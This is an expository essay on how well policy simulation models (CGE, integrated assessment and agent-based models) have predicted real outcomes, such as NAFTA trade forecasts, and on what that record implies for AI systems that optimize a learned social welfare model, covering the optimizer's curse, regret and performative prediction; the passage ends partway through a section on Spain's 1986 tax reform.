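# What the track record of policy simulation models implies for AI that optimizes a learned model of social welfare

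## What policy models are and what optimizing a learned welfare model would mean

A policy simulation model is a computer model that takes a policy as input and returns its predicted effects on a society or an economy. Governments have relied on such models for decades, mostly for decisions that they cannot try out first. A country cannot join a free trade area for a year, note the results and start again. In symbols, the model is a function:

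$$y = f(\text{policy}, \text{shocks})$$

The policy is whatever the government controls, such as a tariff schedule, a carbon tax or an order to close schools. The shocks are everything else that affects the result, including the oil price, a recession abroad or a new variant of a virus. The output $y$ is a list of outcomes, often a very long one, which might include the production of each industry or the income of each type of household. The function $f$ is somebody's account of cause and effect. Every part of government relies on such an account, as Mulgan (2026) points out in *Knowledge Twins*, though it often stays implicit. Writing it as equations at least lets other people run and check it.

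Every $f$ contains parameters, numbers such as how much people cut their driving when petrol prices rise. Calibration means setting those numbers so that the model reproduces the data of a chosen base period. A model can match its base period perfectly and still get the response to a new policy wrong, because many functions can fit the same data and predict different responses.

### Three families of model

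Computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, also called applied general equilibrium models, describe an economy as a set of industries and households in which prices adjust until all markets clear. In the typical trade version that Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach (2016) describe in *Quantitative Trade Models*, each industry combines labour and capital with the products of other industries, and one representative household per country spends its income on the resulting goods. The model treats German and Japanese cars as different products, so a country can both import and export cars. To calibrate the model, the modeller takes the national accounts and a table of what each industry buys from every other, sets all base-year prices to one, and chooses parameters that make the model match that year exactly. The elasticity that governs how strongly buyers switch to imports when imports get cheaper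 cannot be estimated from a single year's table, because that requires data on how trade responded to past changes in cost. Modellers usually take this elasticity from other studies, whose estimates differ with the method, and the predicted effect of a tariff cut depends heavily on it. Since the 1980s, CGE models have been the dominant tool for judging trade reforms, including the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994, and one widely used database now supplies the tables for 140 countries.

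Integrated assessment models (IAMs) represent the economy, energy use and the climate in one system. They come in two kinds. Small cost-benefit models, of which William Nordhaus's DICE is the best known, include a formula for the economic damage caused by warming, and modellers use them to find the level of emission cuts that best balances cost against damage. US agencies have used these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, for use in appraising regulations. Large process-based models describe power plants, fuels and land use in detail, generally leave out climate damage, and compute the cheapest way to meet a target such as limiting warming to 2 °C. Modellers tune them to an observed starting period, though different combinations of parameters can reproduce the same history. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate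 Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, drew on 1,134 scenarios from 30 global models of this kind for its fifth assessment report, and national governments use such models when setting emission targets.

Agent-based models (ABMs) simulate many individual people or firms following rules, and add up what they do. The modeller specifies what each agent knows and owns, how it behaves, whom it meets and under what institutions, then runs the simulation. The economy need not be in equilibrium at each step, as Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic World Model*. In an epidemic model, the agents might live in households, go to school or work, and infect each other there. The modeller Joshua Epstein summed up the aim as "if you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." Because modellers can write any rule, an ABM can have a great many parameters, and few of them can be read directly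 from data, which makes calibration difficult. In *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models*, the economist Leigh Tesfatsion therefore separates four checks: on the inputs, on the processes, on the fit to the data used to build the model, and on the prediction of data that the modeller held back. Epidemiologists have used ABMs to study contact tracing, and in 2015 the US Institute of Medicine published an assessment of their use for tobacco regulation.

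### Scoring the outcomes

A list of outcomes does not yet rank one policy above another. For that one needs a social welfare function, a rule that gives each social outcome a single score for how good it is. A simple one adds up the logarithms of everybody's income:

$$W = \sum_i \log(\text{income}_i)$$

With logarithms, doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to the score, whether the person starts from 10,000 or from 100,000. An extra thousand therefore counts for more at the bottom than at the top. Suppose a model predicts the following incomes, in thousands, for a society of two people under three policies:

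| Policy | Incomes | Sum | Sum of logarithms | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 80 | 100 | 7.38 | 20 |
| B | 30 and 60 | 90 | 7.50 | 30 |
| C | 38 and 45 | 83 | 7.44 | 38 |

Policy A wins on the sum, B on the logarithms and C on the lowest income. Better economic data would not settle which column to use. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* that all three rules belong to one family,

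$$M = \Big(\sum_i w_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $u_i$ is how well off person $i$ is, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and $p$ sets how much inequality matters. At $p = 1$ the formula is a weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes a product, which with equal weights ranks outcomes exactly as the sum of logarithms does, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. Declining to choose is not an option either: a plain average is itself a judgment about how value should be distributed, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) reminds computer scientists. Researchers who train AI systems to set taxes have made quite different choices. In *The AI Economist* (2020) the score is equality multiplied by productivity.

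### Joining the two parts

In a combined model, the outcome model $f$ predicts what happens under each policy, and $W$ scores the prediction. A policy's score is $W(f(\text{policy}))$, averaged over possible shocks if the modeller allows for them, and optimizing the model means searching for the policy with the highest score. This is not new in itself, since DICE has had a welfare function and an optimizer from the start.

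A learned welfare model combines an outcome model with a social welfare function to score policies, with at least one of the two fitted to data by machine learning. Mi and colleagues built one with a learned outcome model. They trained neural networks on US household surveys from 2014 to 2018 to predict how a family changes its spending and working hours, and connected these simulated families to a calibrated model of firms, banks and government. A large language model agent then proposed tax policies, simulated each one and picked the best. When the goal was social welfare, simulated welfare in the final year was 34.4% higher, and simulated GDP 11.1% lower, than when the same language model chose taxes without the simulator. It is unknown whether a real country would see either change, and Mi and colleagues say that such counterfactual responses have no observed ground truth.

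Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, fitted both an outcome model and a welfare function to data. Their model of the COVID-19 pandemic, calibrated on 2020 US data, predicts infections, deaths and unemployment from the strictness of each state's restrictions and from federal payments to citizens. Their welfare function is a weighted sum of a health index and an economic index. They inferred each government's weight by choosing the one under which its actual policies scored best. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a score, to find policies that raised the federal welfare score by 4.7% in simulation.

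In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model played all hundred simulated workers, each with a written biography, and chose their working hours. A planner running on the same model revised the tax schedule after each simulated year. The planner's schedule scored 93% higher than the actual US federal schedule on the stated welfare formula. In that experiment, the language model also judged whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfaction lowered the worker's utility. A quirk of the language model could therefore distort both the predicted behaviour and the measure of welfare at once.

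Someone who doubts an elasticity in a CGE model can find it, change it and run the model again, whereas the weights of a neural network are not labelled with what they represent. A learned model can also reproduce spending levels well but predict changes poorly, and the effect of a policy is a change. The spending levels that Mi and colleagues simulated overlapped with the observed distribution by 94.9%, but their networks had a normalized error of 0.88 on changes in individual spending, where predicting the average change for everybody would give 1. Some of that error is noise in individual households, which cancels out in totals. Simulating more households does not by itself make the predictions accurate. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million synthetic household personas, and its trained decision model predicts consumers' financial choices 2.8 percentage points better than always guessing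 the most common answer.

Automated search can score far more policies than a person would draft, including absurd ones that a civil servant writing three options would leave out without thinking, unless its designers have ruled them out. In the pandemic model, simulated governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each picked from ten levels of restriction, a simulated federal government set the payments to citizens, and all of them could revise their choices as conditions changed. Where the simulator is too slow for this, researchers use statistical methods to search with fewer runs, as *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) does with a computationally demanding agent-based model, or they train a fast imitation of the simulator and search that, as *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with a climate model. The latter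 paper compares the policies produced with the original and the imitation, but does not claim to have proved the two equivalent.

One learned model has passed a test on people it was not trained on. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game for real money, trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted, and used reinforcement learning to find the rule for sharing the proceeds that would win the most votes. New human players preferred that rule to each of three standard alternatives, giving it between 54.5% and 66.2% of the vote. But researchers can collect new data and retrain after every attempt at a ten-round game, which they can't do with a national tax system.

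No government in these studies let the optimizer make its decisions. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* comes closer to ordinary policy advice. It assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures with an automated multi-agent method and recommends a strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. Officials can also use simulated citizens for much narrower tasks. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes AI personas that help officials spot how the public might misread a message.

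### The argument to test

The case for expecting trouble from optimizing a learned welfare model has four premises.

1. Policy models have often mispredicted the effects of policy.
2. The causes of those errors also affect models learned from data.
3. Optimization seeks out a model's errors, because a policy whose score is too high is more likely to come top.
4. The measure of welfare contains errors of its own.

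Conclusion: a policy that maximizes a learned welfare model may do much worse than its score.

Each premise has some support. Kehoe and colleagues, who want CGE models to succeed, conclude that they "do not have a good track record" in predicting which industries a trade reform will expand. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained neural networks on data from the kind of macroeconomic model that central banks use, so the right answer was always known. The networks did well under familiar conditions, but after extreme shocks their error rose to as much as about 40 times its usual level. The claim about optimization rests on the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate. As for the measure of welfare, the pandemic planner of Trott and colleagues cut federal payments to citizens from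 630 billion dollars to about 35 billion. Its score counted deaths and total output but not how income was spread across households, so relief for people who had lost their jobs did not in itself raise the score.

A model can still rank a short list of policies tolerably well if its errors are small compared with the real differences between them, so a poor historical record alone would not establish the conclusion. But the search turns scattered errors into a consistent bias towards overrated policies, whether the errors are in $f$ or in $W$.

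The conclusion also concerns only disappointment, the gap between a policy's score and the welfare it actually brings. Disappointment can differ from regret, which is the welfare lost by adopting the recommended policy instead of the best one available. If a model overrates every policy by the same amount, the government that follows it will be disappointed but will still have chosen the best policy. For someone deciding whether to use such a system, regret matters more than disappointment, and so does the comparison with what the government would have done otherwise.

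Opponents of this argument have four main replies. Many modellers, especially in climate research, say their models calculate what would follow from stated assumptions and were never forecasts. Others expect more data to fix the errors. Xu roughly halved the error of the more flexible networks after extreme shocks by adding training data on rare conditions, but a structural economic model had to generate those data because no single history contains them. Defenders of modelling hold that even a flawed model beats unaided judgment. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) illustrates this with British policies that four men settled overnight in Downing Street "with a pizza and a beer or two". Finally, some argue that robust methods can limit the damage from model errors. When Trott and colleagues made infections and unemployment respond more or less strongly to restrictions than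 they had estimated, the AI policies still outperformed the real ones in most cases and stopped doing so only under strong distortions.

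## Three ways a policy model can be right or wrong

A policy model can be useful in at least three ways. It can forecast what will happen, predict the causal effect of a policy, or rank the available policies in the right order. A model can do any one of these well and the others badly, so a track record means little until one knows which of them it measures.

### Forecasts and effects

The economist Trygve Haavelmo compared two users of models in 1943, in a passage that Manski (2019) quotes in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. An astronomer cannot interfere with the planets and only wants to know where they will be. A planner intends to change something and wants to know what difference the change will make. The astronomer needs a forecast. The planner needs a causal effect, which is the difference between what happens with the policy and what would have happened without it:

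$$\text{effect} = f(\text{policy}, \text{shocks}) - f(\text{no policy}, \text{shocks})$$

The shocks are the same in both terms. Nobody ever observes both terms, because a country either adopts the policy or does not.

Suppose a government cuts a tax. The cut adds 1% to output, but a recession abroad takes away 3%, so output falls by 2%. Before the cut, two models had made these predictions (all figures are invented, in per cent of output):

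| | Effect of the tax cut | Effect of other shocks | Output with the cut | Output without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | +1 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Model 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Model 2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Model 1 forecast the total perfectly, but a government that trusted it would have kept the tax, and output would have fallen by 3%. Model 2 failed to predict the recession and its forecast was off by four points, but a government that trusted it would have chosen the right policy. A finance ministry estimating how much it will have to borrow should still prefer Model 1, because borrowing depends on the total.

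Any observed change combines the effect of the policy with the effects of everything else that happened. *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test* (Adão, Costinot and Donaldson, 2024) therefore argues that the usual checks, which compare predicted with observed changes, "mix up causal analysis and forecasting". In simulated economies where the true effect of tariffs was known, the correlation between predictions and data could rise as the model's error about that effect grew. The paper's own instrumental-variable test avoids this problem by using only tariff changes unrelated to other shocks. A low correlation after a trade reform may reflect a recession that the model was not meant to predict, which weakens the first premise of the argument against learned welfare models. The same problem weakens the case for the models just as much when the correlation is high.

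*Everything Is Prediction* argues that no amount of predictive accuracy can establish the effect of an intervention without further assumptions, and that a variable may predict an outcome well because it is a consequence of that outcome. For example, the number of people claiming unemployment benefit is an excellent predictor of unemployment, but making the benefit harder to claim would reduce the number of claims without necessarily creating any jobs.

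### Ranking and regret

A government can make some decisions without knowing the size of a policy's causal effect. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three demands on a model that guides interventions. Its cases come from marketing, but the distinction also applies to policy. To decide how much to spend on a programme, a government needs to know the size of the programme's effect. To decide whether to adopt a programme with a fixed cost, it needs to know only whether the benefit exceeds the cost. To pick one programme from a list, it needs to know only how the programmes' effects rank.

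An optimizer picks from a very long list. It does not need the whole order, only a policy at or near the true top. In symbols, regret is:

$$\text{Regret} = W(\text{best policy}) - W(\text{chosen policy})$$

Here $W$ scores what would really happen under each policy, whatever the model predicts. If only output counts, following Model 1 in the tax example loses 1% of output, and following Model 2 loses none. Regret calculated from the model's own predictions is always zero, because the optimizer chose the policy the model scored highest. This is why Manski argues for judging a model-based decision across all the states of the world one considers possible, including those the model leaves out.

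How much regret a model causes depends on how its errors vary from policy to policy, and only loosely on how large they are. Take three policies and two further models:

| Policy | True welfare gain | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Q | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| R | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Model 3 overrates every policy by 5 but still ranks P first, so regret is zero. Model 4's errors never exceed 0.4, but it ranks Q first, so regret is 0.5. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) make the same point about targeted advertising in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, where they argue that the model with the larger error in its estimated effects can lead to better decisions.

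A short derivation shows what matters. Let $e$ be the amount by which a model overrates a policy. The chosen policy has a model score at least as high as that of the truly best one, so

$$W(\text{chosen}) + e(\text{chosen}) \ge W(\text{best}) + e(\text{best})$$

and, rearranging,

$$\text{Regret} \le e(\text{chosen}) - e(\text{best})$$

Any error common to both policies cancels. For Model 4 the bound is 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7, and the actual regret is 0.5.

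A common error cancels only under two conditions. First, it must also apply to the option of doing nothing. If Model 3 scored the status quo correctly at zero, it would recommend a policy that did harm, as long as the harm was less than 5. An unforeseen recession usually meets this condition, at least roughly, because it arrives whatever the government does. Second, the error must be equal in the welfare scores. An equal error in the predicted outcomes can still change the ranking. In the earlier example of two people under three policies, B ranked first on the sum of logarithms, with incomes of 30 and 60 thousand against 20 and 80 under A. If a model overstates everybody's income by 30 thousand under every policy, A ranks first. Overstating all incomes by the same percentage would not have changed the order.

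Some researchers now train models to predict the order of effects directly. *Rank-Learner* (2026), for example, ranks individuals by how much they would benefit from a treatment. Some evidence also suggests that language models predict order better than size. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have simply read the results. This is encouraging for ranking policies with a learned model, though such experiments are very different from a tax reform.

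### Fit and backtests

An exact fit to past data proves little when a model has enough free parameters. In the tax example, output fell by 2%. An economist who believes that the cut lowered output by 1% can set the effect of other shocks to −1%. One who believes that it raised output by 1% can set that effect to −3%, and one who believes that it raised output by 5% can set it to −7%. All three models match the data exactly. Adão and colleagues say that the prevalent approach in trade economics is to include so many free parameters that the model fits the data at any date. This is reasonable in that a model meant to isolate the effect of a tariff need not explain every other shock, but the fit then provides no evidence about the tariff.

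A backtest, the last of Tesfatsion's four checks, is harder to pass because the modeller cannot tune parameters to fit data that were held back. A model fitted to temporary features of one period will tend to fail in another. *Prediction--the Quintessential Policy Model Validation Test* reviews only three policy models, but finds that predicting data still unknown to the modellers could expose weaknesses hidden by a good historical fit. Even when data are properly held back, a backtest may suffer from hindsight, since a modeller who lived through a financial crisis will probably include banks in the model.

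A backtest on totals is still a test of forecasting, and Model 1 would have passed it. Testing causal effects requires withholding the results of an experiment, or of something close to one. Li and Ji (2026) did this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an international experiment that tested how 11 interventions affected climate attitudes and behaviour among 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models predicted each participant's responses from a personal profile. Their average error on individual responses was 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, almost as low as the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regression models. Their error on the effects of the interventions was about 9 points, twice that of the regression models, which was just over 4. Across countries, the correlation between error on individual responses and error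 on effects was only 0.10.

Li and Ji then chose among prompts as a practitioner would have to, by their fit in the control group. The prompt with the best fit increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons. Another prompt reduced that error in eight of nine, but its fit did not reliably distinguish it from the others. Part of the problem was that the simulated people were too consistent. Belief in climate change correlated at 0.11 with climate-friendly action among real participants, but at 0.39 or more in one model's simulated responses, depending on the prompt. The three language models were small and are now dated, so current ones may make smaller errors, but fit alone could not confirm that.

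### Projections

Two glossaries from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) support the reply that policy models do not make forecasts. The *Annex VII Glossary* defines projections as conditional on assumptions "that may or may not be realized", and the *Annex I Glossary* states that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts". On this view, the modeller vouches for the function $f$ and leaves the reader to judge the inputs.

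The defence is fair for errors in the inputs. A modeller who calculated emissions for a world of rapid economic growth made no mistake if growth turned out slow. But the defence does not cover errors in $f$ itself, which one can look for afterwards by checking the scenario whose assumptions came closest to what happened. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) did this in their *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. The hub combined the projections of several teams, usually under four scenarios at a time. In half of its 14 published rounds, a virus variant that the scenarios had not allowed for made the assumptions wrong, on average 22 weeks in. Howerton and colleagues excluded those weeks. If the models were sound, the projections with the most realistic assumptions should then have been the most accurate, and in 24 of 42 comparisons they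 were. In the other 18 they were not, which suggests that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons and that wrong assumptions excuse only some of the errors. Howerton and colleagues point out that a decision about an intervention depends on the contrast between scenarios with and without it, which their study did not test.

The defence doesn't protect someone who acts on the result. A modeller can claim only that policy P comes out best if certain assumptions hold. An official who adopts P is betting that the assumptions will hold, or that P will do nearly as well if they fail, and is also relying on $f$. The policy is the only input that the official can make true by deciding. Manski uses the term "as-if optimization" for the common practice of estimating a model and then making the decision that would be best if the estimate were accurate. An automated optimizer does the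 same thing faster. The official can repeat the search under every scenario, and if P comes out best each time, the choice between scenarios no longer matters. If different policies come out best, somebody has to forecast how likely each scenario is.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Haavelmo's astronomer has another advantage, since planets do not react to forecasts as people do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts a road will be empty, which leads drivers to switch to it and fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described.

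Imagine an epidemic that would put 80,000 people in hospital if nobody saw it coming. Suppose that for every 10,000 admissions in the official forecast, people become careful enough to prevent 6,000. In thousands, the outcome $y$ depends on the published forecast $\hat{y}$ as follows:

$$y = 80 - 0.6\,\hat{y}$$

If officials publish a forecast of 80,000, only 32,000 people go to hospital and the forecast looks badly wrong, even though it was correct about what would have happened had it not been published. If they publish 50,000, exactly 50,000 people go to hospital. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that at least one forecast that comes true when published must exist whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends the result to outcomes that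 jump as the forecast changes, by letting the forecaster randomize, and shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently from data.

But the forecast that comes true does less good than an exaggerated one. Publishing a forecast of 50,000 admissions leads to 18,000 more admissions than publishing 80,000, and publishing a wildly exaggerated 100,000 would reduce admissions to 20,000. An optimizer that could choose public forecasts as well as policies would therefore score the 100,000 forecast highest, unless its model also included the loss of trust.

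This makes the historical record hard to interpret. When a model predicts disaster and none follows, the model may have been wrong, or people may have acted on its warning. Telling which happened requires knowing what the model would have predicted given what people actually did.

A harmful model can also look accurate because using it makes its predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example. A cancer centre wants to spare patients needless radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would benefit more therefore go untreated and die sooner, and the model separates long from short survival at least as well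 as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that if a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed the outcomes.

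## The record of general equilibrium models of trade and tax policy

Trade agreements are good tests of computable general equilibrium (CGE) models because they take effect on known dates and customs offices record imports and exports of each product before and after. Even so, economists have seldom checked the models' forecasts against what happened. Timothy Kehoe of the University of Minnesota, who had helped build some of the models, did much of this checking with his co-authors.

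### From a tariff cut to a trade forecast

The standard rule for how buyers in a CGE model divide their spending between home and foreign goods, named after the economist Paul Armington, is:

$$\frac{\text{imports}}{\text{home goods}} = k\left(\frac{\text{price of home goods}}{\text{price of imports}}\right)^{\sigma}$$

The exponent $\sigma$, the Armington elasticity, sets how readily buyers switch, and calibration to the base year fixes the constant $k$.

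Suppose a country abolishes a tariff of 9%, roughly the average between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1989. The price of imports falls by a factor of 1.09, so the ratio of imports to home goods rises by a factor of $1.09^{\sigma}$. This ratio rises by 30% if the elasticity $\sigma$ is 3, and it doubles if the elasticity is 8. The model then computes a new equilibrium, in which home producers have lost sales and buy less from their suppliers, workers have moved to other industries, and prices and wages have adjusted until every market clears again. The forecast is the difference between this equilibrium and the base year.

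In the standard model of the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), which the World Bank and many governments use, the elasticity averages about 7 but ranges from 1.8 for some minerals to 34.4 for gas. Estimates based on temporary price changes tend to be too low for predicting the effects of a permanent tariff cut.

The constant $k$ causes a different problem. If Canadians bought hardly any Mexican cars in the base year, $k$ is set low to represent a weak taste for them, and it stays low when the tariff is removed. Even if removing the tariff doubles this trade, the amount is still tiny. If the base-year figure was zero, $k$ is zero too, and no tariff cut can produce any trade in the model.

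### The NAFTA forecasts

Several teams used CGE models to predict the effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) before it came into force in 1994. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared three of the most prominent models with the data and concluded that they "drastically underestimated" the effect on North American trade. The models also missed much of the pattern across industries.

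The country totals in the economist Serge Shikher's *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA* show the size of the shortfall most clearly. They cover one of the three models, Brown-Deardorff-Stern, and are percentage changes relative to each country's GDP.

| | Predicted | Actual, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 4.3 | 66.7 |
| Canadian imports | 4.2 | 58.2 |
| Mexican exports | 50.8 | 120.3 |
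| Mexican imports | 34.0 | 64.2 |
| US exports | 2.9 | 39.2 |
| US imports | 2.3 | 46.2 |

The gap exaggerates the model's error, because the actual figures also include nearly two decades of trade growth from other causes. The model correctly predicted that Mexico's exports would grow the most by a wide margin, and its predictions across the six rows have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcomes.

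The model did much worse at predicting which industries would grow, a question that had dominated the policy debate. *Using the New Products Margin to Predict the Industry-Level Impact* (Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl, 2013) compared the model's forecasts for 23 industries with export growth from 1989 to 2009. It used a weighted correlation, in which large industries count for more. A correlation of 1 would mean that predicted and actual growth lined up perfectly, and 0 that the predictions were no guide to which industries grew faster. Across the six trade flows between the three countries, the weighted average correlation was zero, with a range from −0.28 for Canadian exports to the United States to 0.39 for US exports to Canada.

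Some individual predictions were far off. The model predicted that Mexico's exports of electrical machinery to the United States would rise by 178% relative to Mexican GDP and its clothing exports by 19%. Electrical machinery exports actually rose by 47% and clothing exports by 449%. Ending the comparison in 2007, before the financial crisis cut world trade, raised the average correlation only to 0.05.

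The other two models fared little better. For Canada's trade with the world, the Cox-Harris model scored 0.06 on exports and 0.04 on imports. The Sobarzo model of Mexico scored −0.12 on imports from its neighbours and 0.43 on exports. The export score was the best result of the three models, but the model predicted that exports would fall relative to GDP in 14 of 21 industries, and they fell in only six.

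These models made different assumptions about competition and economies of scale, but their forecasts were about equally poor. Comparing them with one another would therefore not have revealed the errors, and the models' agreement in 1992 was not a sign of reliability.

### Little-traded products

Because the fault might have lain with the models of the early 1990s, Kehoe and colleagues tested the current GTAP model on four later agreements: US agreements with Australia and Chile, and Chinese agreements with Chile and New Zealand. Officials had used GTAP or its extensions to assess many of these deals in advance. For each agreement, they calibrated the model to 2004, set all tariffs between the two partners to zero, and compared the predicted change in each industry's exports with the actual change between 2002 and 2015. They excluded two flows that had changed for obvious outside reasons,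 US petroleum exports to Chile because of fracking and Australian beef exports to the United States because of mad cow disease.

As a benchmark, they used a single statistic that requires no economic model. They listed every product that one country sold to the other, from the least traded to the most, and marked products from the bottom of the list until these made up 10% of the total. An industry's score is the share of its exports that comes from the marked products. In 2005, for example, such products made up 67% of US textile exports to South Korea but only 7% of US pottery exports. The prediction is simply that industries with higher scores will grow faster. The correlations with actual growth were:

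| Exports | GTAP model | Share of little-traded products |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to United States | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| United States to Chile | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to United States | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China to Chile | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile to China | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China to New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.49 |

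The simple statistic beat the model in all eight cases. On NAFTA, it also beat the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model in all six cases, averaging 0.39.

Canadian chemical exports to the United States show why an industry's share of little-traded products can help predict its export growth. The Brown-Deardorff-Stern model predicted that these exports would fall by 3% relative to Canadian GDP, but they doubled. Of the industry's 318 products, 296 had been little traded in 1989, and exports of these grew by 187% in total, compared with 47% for the rest. Growth among the little-traded products was very uneven. Exports of sulphonamides, a class of drugs, rose more than thirtyfold, while chlorine exports fell. A press article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can macromodels and simulations be trusted?* (2006) gives a similar case from Mexico, where cars rose from under 1% of exports to Canada before NAFTA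 to more than 15% by 1999.

Armington's rule excludes this kind of growth because it only scales up existing trade. A barrier may be the reason a good sells badly, but a model of this type infers what a country is good at from what it sells while the barriers are still in place, as Kehoe explained in a 2014 keynote summarized as *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*.

The economist Costas Arkolakis has proposed a mechanism that could fill the gap. Exporters have to spend money to find foreign customers, and each additional customer costs more to reach because fewer people are left who haven't heard of the product. When a tariff falls, a firm with few foreign customers can therefore expand more cheaply than one that already reaches most buyers. In a CGE model, this would mean a higher elasticity for industries with many little-traded products, and a different elasticity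 for each pair of countries. Kehoe and colleagues knew of no applied model with this feature.

The statistic does not show that the trade agreements caused the growth. It contains no information about tariffs, and trade in little-traded products may grow quickly without any agreement. Kehoe and Ruhl had found the same pattern in periods of rapid economic growth. The statistic also cannot replace a model, because it cannot predict what will happen to wages or to countries outside the agreement. Kehoe calls it "atheoretical". But it uses only data from before the reform, so a forecaster could have calculated it in time, and it shows that the industry pattern was partly predictable.

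A model built on newer theory also predicted poorly. Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro published a NAFTA model in 2015 that explains trade by differences in productivity and trade costs instead of national tastes. When Kehoe and colleagues compared its predictions with actual outcomes, the correlations ranged from 0.54 for US exports to Mexico to −0.68 for Mexican exports to Canada, with an average of −0.01. Removing the links between industries, a feature that distinguishes CGE models from simpler ones, left the average almost unchanged.

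### Trade and welfare

A model can be badly wrong about trade and still be roughly right about welfare. For a wide class of trade models, Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare proved a formula that Kehoe and colleagues quote:

$$\hat{w} = \hat{\lambda}^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the factor by which welfare changes, $\hat{\lambda}$ is the factor by which the share of spending on domestic goods changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly spending on imports responds to trade costs.

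Take a country that spends 80% of its income at home, and let the cost of importing fall by a factor of 1.09. If wages stay the same and $\varepsilon$ is 3, the home share falls to about 76% and welfare rises by 1.9%. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the home share falls to 67% and welfare rises by 2.3%. The increase in import share is three times as large in the second case, but the gain in welfare is only slightly larger. When buyers switch easily, the home and foreign goods must be close substitutes, so each switch is worth little to them. (Abolishing a tariff brings a smaller gain than this, because the government loses the revenue.)

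Before NAFTA, general equilibrium models predicted a welfare gain of 2 to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and none for Canada, according to Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*. *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015) notes that later studies generally found that the effects on welfare, prices and employment were indeed small. The effect on trade, however, was large. The models would probably not have misled a government that only had to decide whether to sign.

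Other decisions still depend on the industry pattern. A government that wants to retrain workers before their factories close has to know which factories will close, and so does anyone whose social welfare function gives extra weight to people made worse off. Errors about individual industries can also distort the estimate of the total gain. Countries gain most from importing goods that have no close substitutes at home, and the economist Ralph Ossa found that letting the trade elasticity differ between industries greatly increases the estimated gains from trade.

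### The Spanish tax reform

CGE models have done better on taxes. In 1986 Spain joined the European Community and replaced a complicated set of indirect taxes, including one on turnover at every stage of production, with a value-added tax. Kehoe was on the team that modelled the reform in 1985–86. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model*, Kehoe, Polo and Sancho (1995) compared the model's results with what happened. They found that it had performed well, particularly once they added two outside shocks, a collapse in the world oil price and a drought that hurt Spanish farming.

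The detailed figures, which Kehoe (2014), in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*, reproduces, call for some care. For consumer prices in nine categories, the correlation between the model and the data was:

| What the model included | Correlation with actual price changes |
|---|---|
| Tax reform only | −0.08 |
| Oil and drought only | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.94 |

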